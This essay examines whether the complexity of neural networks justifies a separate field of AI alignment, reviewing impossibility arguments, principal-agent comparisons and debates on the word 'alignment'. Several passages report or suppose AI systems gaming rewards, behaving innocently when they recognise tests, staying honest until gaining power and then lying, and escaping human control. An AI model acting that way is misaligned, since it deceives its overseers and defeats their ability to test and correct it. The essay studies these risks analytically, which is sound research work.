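Some participants argue that the complexity is irreducible. Mathematical knowledge is compact because a person who forgets a theorem can often derive it again. History and biology contain many facts, such as dates, that reasoning can't recover, and a system that predicts human writing needs a great many of them. These participants compare such a system to Microsoft Windows and Office, which by one estimate contain 400 million lines of code. TeX, a typesetting program, produces excellent documents with a tiny fraction of that code, but its users have to learn strict rules. Office lets people put almost anything anywhere, so its code has to cover a huge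 number of cases. On this view, only the training procedure has a clean design, and the network it produces is mostly a collection of special cases.

The other side replies that Office shows the opposite. Its programmers could build it only because it reuses a fairly small number of ideas, and someone who understands those ideas can change one part without memorising the rest. Researchers have also found tidy structures in language models, such as one that represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Large networks may work well because they give training more chances to find a simple solution. The lottery ticket hypothesis, for example, holds that a trained network contains a much smaller one that performs about as well.

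If that applied to large language models, engineers should be able to delete most of the weights without making the models noticeably worse. Sceptics say this is impossible with a well-trained model. They suspect that researchers who got more encouraging results used networks with spare capacity or accepted poor performance. The sceptics think training uses spare parameters to learn the next most useful regularity and then to memorise facts, so few go unused. But the deletion test is crude, because it could miss a simple structure spread across all the weights. Qiu and colleagues' student-and-teacher method also shows that a language model can have a description much shorter than its file of weights, though still far too long for a person to remember.

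Another participant, who believes that the complexity is mostly irreducible, raised a puzzle for both sides. Networks with fewer than ten million parameters can learn English grammar from simple stories. The basic laws of motion don't seem much more complicated, yet video generators often produce scenes that violate them. Training evidently doesn't always find a short description when there is one. One possible reason is that a network passes each input through a fixed series of layers. A program can store a rule once and repeat it in a loop, but a network without loops may need a separate copy of the rule for each repetition.

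Both sides could be partly right. A telephone directory has a long minimal description but a very simple design, and people who know the design can use it without memorising any numbers. The important question for alignment is whether the things that determine a system's aims are part of its design or scattered among its details, like the entries in a directory. Neither side has evidence about this.

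The 432-parameter network suggests that the detail of the world doesn't fully explain why networks are hard to understand. Its task involves no history or biology, and a program of a few lines can do it perfectly. The researchers also built a network by hand, with 22 hidden units instead of 16, that is 99 per cent accurate and works in a way they understand. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to the units in their own design. So training can produce a mechanism that is hard to follow even when an easy one exists. This doesn't show that the mechanism is irreducible, because someone may still find a short explanation.

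The disagreement affects what kind of assurance people should expect. One defender of irreducible complexity thinks alignment is still achievable, but that any guarantees will be loose, like a promise that a rocket will land somewhere in a certain region, with no prediction of its position at each moment. A critic replied that if networks really are irreducibly complex, nobody could ever understand one well enough to trust a system more intelligent than people.

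For now, people deciding whether to release a large trained network have to rely mainly on tests of its behaviour, because nobody knows how to build a mechanistic model of such a network. The limit on human memory isn't the obstacle, since a computer could store the model.

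## Does the argument justify a separate field of AI alignment?

Nobody can describe the atmosphere molecule by molecule, so weather forecasters divide it into boxes several kilometres across and give each box a few averages, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A bacterium contains millions of protein molecules, but biologists can predict how fast it will grow from a much shorter account of its chemistry. Economists forecast inflation without a record of every purchase. A full description of any of these systems, like that of a human brain, would not fit in one mind, and each system has its own science that studies it with approximate models.

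Step 5 claims that AI systems need a dedicated field because nobody can model them exactly. The main objection is that large systems in every field need approximate models, so size does not single out AI. Alignment problems can also arise in small systems. A robot with a network small enough to memorise could still learn to prefer red ground when its engineers wanted it to solve labyrinths.

A separate field therefore needs a different justification. It should have problems that existing fields don't work on, methods that those fields have had no reason to develop, and its own standard of success. Epidemiology meets these conditions, whether or not an epidemic takes more bits to describe than a patient. A doctor treating cholera tries to save the patient, while an epidemiologist tries to find out why one street has more cases than the next. Epidemiologists answer that question by comparing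 whole populations, and they measure success by fewer cases rather than more recoveries.

### What existing fields already offer

Machine-learning researchers study how networks respond to distribution shifts, and control theory explains how a regulator can keep a system within bounds. Psychologists have long experience of inferring people's desires from their behaviour, even when those people are trying to make a good impression. Software engineers can prove that some programs meet their specifications. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

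Economics may have the closest match in the principal-agent problem, where one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may have different interests or know things the principal doesn't. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that AI alignment is a special case of such problems. For example, an employer may be unable to see how hard an employee works, or to judge an applicant's ability before hiring. Even if both sides know what happened, they may be unable to prove it in court. These gaps in information can cause trouble even when the two people want the same thing.

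The comparison between AI systems and employees has a weakness, because an employer knows that people want money and can motivate them with a bonus, whereas nobody can be sure what a trained network will pursue. LaCroix says that an AI system has no values of its own, only the objective that people program into it, but a trained system need not pursue that objective. Software verification has a gap too, because a proof needs a specification and nobody has written one for "does what its users intend". Existing fields might still fill these gaps without a new field.

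### Why computer security needs its own methods

Engineers who send files over a noisy line often attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. With a common 32-bit checksum, random damage goes undetected about one time in four billion. But someone who wants to alter the file can make any change and then adjust four more bytes to restore the original checksum. To detect deliberate changes, engineers use a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key.

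The problem and the remedy are the same whether the file is a hundred bytes long or a terabyte. The new methods are necessary because the errors are no longer random. A security specialist has to ask what an attacker with a given amount of knowledge and computing power could make the system do, and can't learn this from a low failure rate on typical inputs. A larger program does give attackers more places to look for a flaw, but one that nobody attacks needs only ordinary software engineering.

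Security and alignment overlap but differ. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable requests and blocks undesirable ones, and a secure system as one that withstands attempts to force it to behave otherwise. The adversary in that definition is outside the system. Alignment researchers also worry that the system itself may have goals that conflict with its testers' goals.

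### What could make AI systems different from the weather?

Developers train AI systems to do well on whatever measure they use to judge them, whereas the weather doesn't change to suit the forecast. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of a game in which designers reward an agent for its score but want it to finish. The agent may discover a trick that earns more points than finishing would.

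Selection can produce errors that nobody would find in a random sample. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, that score will be about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 will be error. With a million answers, the error rises to about 3.4. The chosen answer is still far better than average, but if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, almost all of a high score may be error.

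The result of this calculation depends on the gap between the score and what people want, and on how hard the system searches, but not on K. Raters may leave such a gap because they can't hold a better model in mind, or simply because they are in a hurry. The problem also occurs outside AI. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship measured under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

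A system may also have a model of the people who study it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* reports that some AI systems act innocently when they recognise a test, in order to pass it. A system doesn't need a long description to do this either. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars passed the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Testers can also use description length to their advantage. If they choose their questions by tossing coins, the system can't have stored the list beforehand, though it may still recognise that it is being tested.

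Models of AI systems also go out of date. The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change, but developers keep replacing their networks with more capable ones, and tests of one version may be a poor guide to the next. The length of the shortest description of the new version given the old one, K(new version | old version), doesn't show how much the behaviour will change. For example, reversing the sign of the quantity that a program maximises takes about one bit and makes the program minimise that quantity instead. Influenza researchers face a milder version of this problem, and review the vaccine's composition twice a year because the virus keeps changing.

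Finally, some errors may allow no second attempt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses this in his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He imagines people testing Bob as the mock dictator of a town before making him the dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI system with a real chance to take power would be in a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced. People would be relying on a theory of how the system thinks that had to work the first time. Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, whose predictions were very accurate but would be wrong for a spacecraft travelling to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

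Spacecraft engineers also often get only one attempt, but they can test most parts in a chamber that simulates space. Whether a first mistake is tolerable depends on how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. A program with a short description could do as much harm as one with a long description.

So each of these difficulties can arise in a system with a short minimal description, and other fields have dealt with at least some form of each. The better case for a field of alignment is that they may all occur in the same system. An examiner has to deal with candidates who study the marking scheme, but doesn't have to worry that one who passes will cause a national catastrophe. Aligning a system that games its tests, recognises them and could do irreversible harm the first time it fails would require methods and a standard of success that no existing field fully supplies. This is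 a reason to have specialists, as computer security does, although they could work within machine learning rather than in a separate field.

### Do impossibility results show that no field could succeed?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from size. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, he argues that alignment is unattainable because a language model can face a practically infinite number of situations and researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of them. He says ChatGPT has around 1.75 trillion parameters.

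A large number of possible situations doesn't by itself make a system's behaviour impossible to verify. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, yet engineers can prove that it adds correctly because one short rule covers every case. Arvan has a better argument that doesn't depend on scale. He compares a system that always tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until a set moment when it gains power over them, then lies to achieve its goals. No observation before that moment could distinguish the two. Arvan chose the first minute of 2026, which has passed, but any later date would work as well.

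A preference for short descriptions partly answers the argument. A century has about 53 million minutes, so specifying one takes about 26 bits. If every extra bit halves a rule's initial probability, a rule to start lying at one particular minute is at least 53 million times less likely than plain honesty. But there are 53 million such rules, and their combined probability cancels this penalty. That leaves only the penalty for the instruction to start lying, which might take 20 bits and make all these rules together a million times less likely than honesty. A system that has other goals and understands its situation needs no set time, because it can behave well for as long as this serves those goals. That rule may be quite short, so the risk depends on how likely training is to produce such goals, and we can't learn that by counting situations.

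Yampolskiy has argued for limits on prediction as well as on explanation. His proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) applies the argument about Deep Blue's moves to a superintelligence, which is by definition more intelligent than any person. He reasons that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions would be as intelligent as it is, so no person could. The proof concerns predicting all of a system's decisions, and Yampolskiy quotes the observation that outcomes can be predictable when actions are not. Running a copy of the system, as with AlphaZero, would also reveal its decisions without making anyone more intelligent.

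His account of incomprehensibility rests on more than memory. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests that an algorithm's complexity could be measured by the lowest level of intelligence needed to design or understand it, regardless of the time and memory it uses. If so, even a short program could be too hard for anyone to understand. This would fit the 432-parameter network that experts have studied but not fully explained, though they may just need more time. But n would then be the wrong quantity to use in the original argument.

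In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove mathematically that misalignment is inevitable. The claimed proof is based on Turing's proof that no general test can tell which programs halt (the halting problem). The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), gives the construction, which takes any program and builds an AI agent that simulates it. If the program halts, the agent's outputs settle to a constant value, and if it never halts, they keep changing. A general method for telling whether an agent's outputs will settle would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

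This step is sound for agents with unlimited memory, but the conclusions that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw from it do not follow. The result rules out a single method that works for every possible agent, but many particular agents are easy to predict. Settling down also differs from being aligned, since an agent could settle on a harmful answer, while a good weather forecaster should keep changing its output. They also conclude, for the same reason, that steering an AI system is impossible. But anyone can make a program halt by switching it off after an hour, even though nobody can predict in general whether a program will halt.

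The team suggests managing misalignment with varied, competing AI systems that keep one another in check. To explore this, they ran ten debates on ethical questions such as euthanasia and analysed 1,029 comments. A human expert tried to provoke a group of commercial models, while two deliberately subversive models joined a group of open ones. The open models changed their opinions more often and produced a wider range of views. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already misaligned.

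A debate with varied opinions isn't evidence that the participants would prevent one another from doing harm. The groups also differed in their number of provocateurs, with two in the open group and one in the other. The preprint also argues that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. If 100 independent agents each have a 1 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Variety therefore helps only if the other agents can stop any that become harmful.

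*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines two older theorems. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they always behave safely. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some systems may be safe even though nobody can prove it from a given set of axioms. Neither theorem applies only to systems with long descriptions. Researchers have designed simple computing machines with fewer than 1,000 internal states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle, if those axioms are consistent. Describing such a machine takes less than 25,000 bits, so a specialist's mind would have room for thousands of these descriptions.

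Melo and colleagues accept the result for arbitrary systems but reject the pessimistic conclusion. Their version of the proof supposes that a program exists that correctly judges whether any AI system is aligned. An adversary could then build a system that contains this checker, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. But developers don't have to accept arbitrary systems. They can start with components whose properties they have proved and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They can also have a second program examine every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. If both programs always halt, no rejected output gets through.

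The hard part is then writing the second program, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. It has to recognise bad outputs, and a system that searches hard for outputs the program accepts may find some that are bad. This is again the problem of optimising against an approximation. The theorems leave room for a field of alignment, but a proof that every output passes a check is useful only to the extent that the check detects bad outputs.

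### Would the same arguments rule out trusting people?

A club treasurer who has behaved honestly for 20 years might be honest, or might be waiting until the account reaches £10 million to steal from it. No audit of those 20 years could show which, so if Arvan's argument shows that nobody can ever trust an AI system, it also shows that nobody can ever trust a treasurer. Arvan partly accepts the comparison. He thinks AI systems can be "adequately aligned" only in the way people are, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour.

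Clubs and governments trust people without proof because they also limit what those people can do. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment, and voters can remove a president whose intentions they never fully knew. Without such limits, people have no reliable way to test whether someone can be trusted, as in Soares's example of a would-be dictator. So the impossibility arguments don't rule out trusting people, institutions or AI systems with limited power. But they do suggest that nobody should rely on a clean record when granting anyone unlimited power.

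In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) says an AI agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He thinks people should hold general AI to no higher standard than well-behaved humans and trained animals, because the qualities useful agents need, such as autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, would also enable them to deceive and disobey. Lifelong learning could also weaken the good behaviour they started with.

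This trade-off doesn't prove that more useful agents must behave worse, because an agent can be able to do harm without tending to do it, as surgeons are. But the phrase "almost always" allows much more harm from a machine than from a person. Someone who makes 100 important decisions a day and gets one in a million disastrously wrong will cause a disaster about once every 27 years. At the same rate, an AI system that makes a billion such decisions a day will cause 1,000 disasters a day. Copies of one system may also share a fault and fail together, whereas people mostly fail one at a time.

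Incentives are also harder to transfer to AI systems. The threat of prison works because most people want to stay out of it, and because the police are about as clever as the people they watch. Either condition could fail for an advanced AI system. Unlike the police, developers can copy a system, rewind it and inspect its weights. Working out how to use these advantages would be a suitable task for specialists.

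### One word for several problems

Step 5 also assumes that everyone agrees what the field would study. In Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, the word covers six different problems:

- preventing a takeover by AI agents
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI systems good at the tasks people specify
- protecting human agency
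- teaching AI agents what humans value
- ensuring good long-term outcomes for society

Different groups treat different problems as the core of alignment and often don't explain why. Many machine-learning researchers count progress on specified tasks as alignment, while others dismiss it as ordinary product development under a safer-sounding name. Soares complains that laboratories use the word "alignment" for superficial results, such as a model that doesn't say bad words. Grietzer criticises the assumption that an AI system must learn everything people value before it can be safe, arguing that people can be kind to their friends without knowing all of their friends' plans.

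Several people who commented on the essay wanted to keep the broad label. One compared it to "ethics", which covers everything from rules for organ donation to whether moral claims can be true. Another preferred to add more precise terms, such as "interpretability" for making AI reasoning intelligible. Keeping the broad label and adding precise terms is a sensible compromise for everyday use, but it doesn't make step 5 sound. The length of a system's description bears most directly on intelligibility, which is only one of the six problems, and a field could make great progress on intelligibility without addressing human agency or who benefits.

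Others object that the word "alignment" makes a political question look technical. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that talk of alignment hides the power to decide which behaviours are desirable, and that the companies promoting alignment most eagerly stand to profit from a common set of norms. Minai doubts that there is any single set of values to align with. LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. In predictive policing, for example, the people the system affects most have the least chance to correct it. A system could do exactly what a police force intends without solving that problem.

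These objections are reasons to share the work with lawyers, political scientists and the public. They don't show that the technical work is unnecessary, because a society that agreed on what an AI system should do would still need people who knew how to make it do that.

### Should theory or experiments define the field?

Soares wants a "science of artificial minds", which is not quite the separate field of step 5. He expects that anyone who understands a network well enough to direct it will also see how to make it more capable, probably before they can direct it. If he is right, alignment research can't be neatly separated from the rest of AI research. He thinks the safest course is to stop developing more capable systems and look for another route to a good future. His second choice is a real science of AI.

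Soares suggests how people could recognise such a science. Researchers would be able to write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and to predict a network's strange failures before anyone found them by trial and error. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how more powerful systems will behave. Without them, he fears, regulators will face many incompatible safety claims and have no way to tell which are sound. The hand-built network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers meets the first test on a tiny scale.

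A commenter argued that the essay undervalues experiments, citing the history of flight. The Wright brothers found that much of the accepted data on wings was wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and tested their own designs. They solved steering on gliders that already flew well enough to make steering worth studying. On this view, researchers who waited for a theory of control before improving their machines would have ended up with neither the theory nor better machines. Experiments on current models might likewise reveal problems that no theorist would have thought of.

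The example is persuasive as long as researchers can survive their failures. The Wrights made around a thousand glides in 1902, and after a bad one they usually just had to repair the glider. Soares is concerned with the first attempt at which failure would be irreversible. He regards research on the insides of current networks as a possible foundation for the science he wants, but he doesn't think success in the laboratory would be enough.

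*Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series of online posts, examines which ways of gaining knowledge about alignment look promising and what each of them assumes. Experiments on current models assume that later models will resemble them in the ways that matter. Researchers can test this by using one generation of models to predict how the next will behave, and publishing the predictions before its release. A theory of artificial minds needs similar testing, because even an elegant theory could be wrong about real networks. But even a long run of correct predictions would be weaker evidence about a system with its first real opportunity to escape human control.
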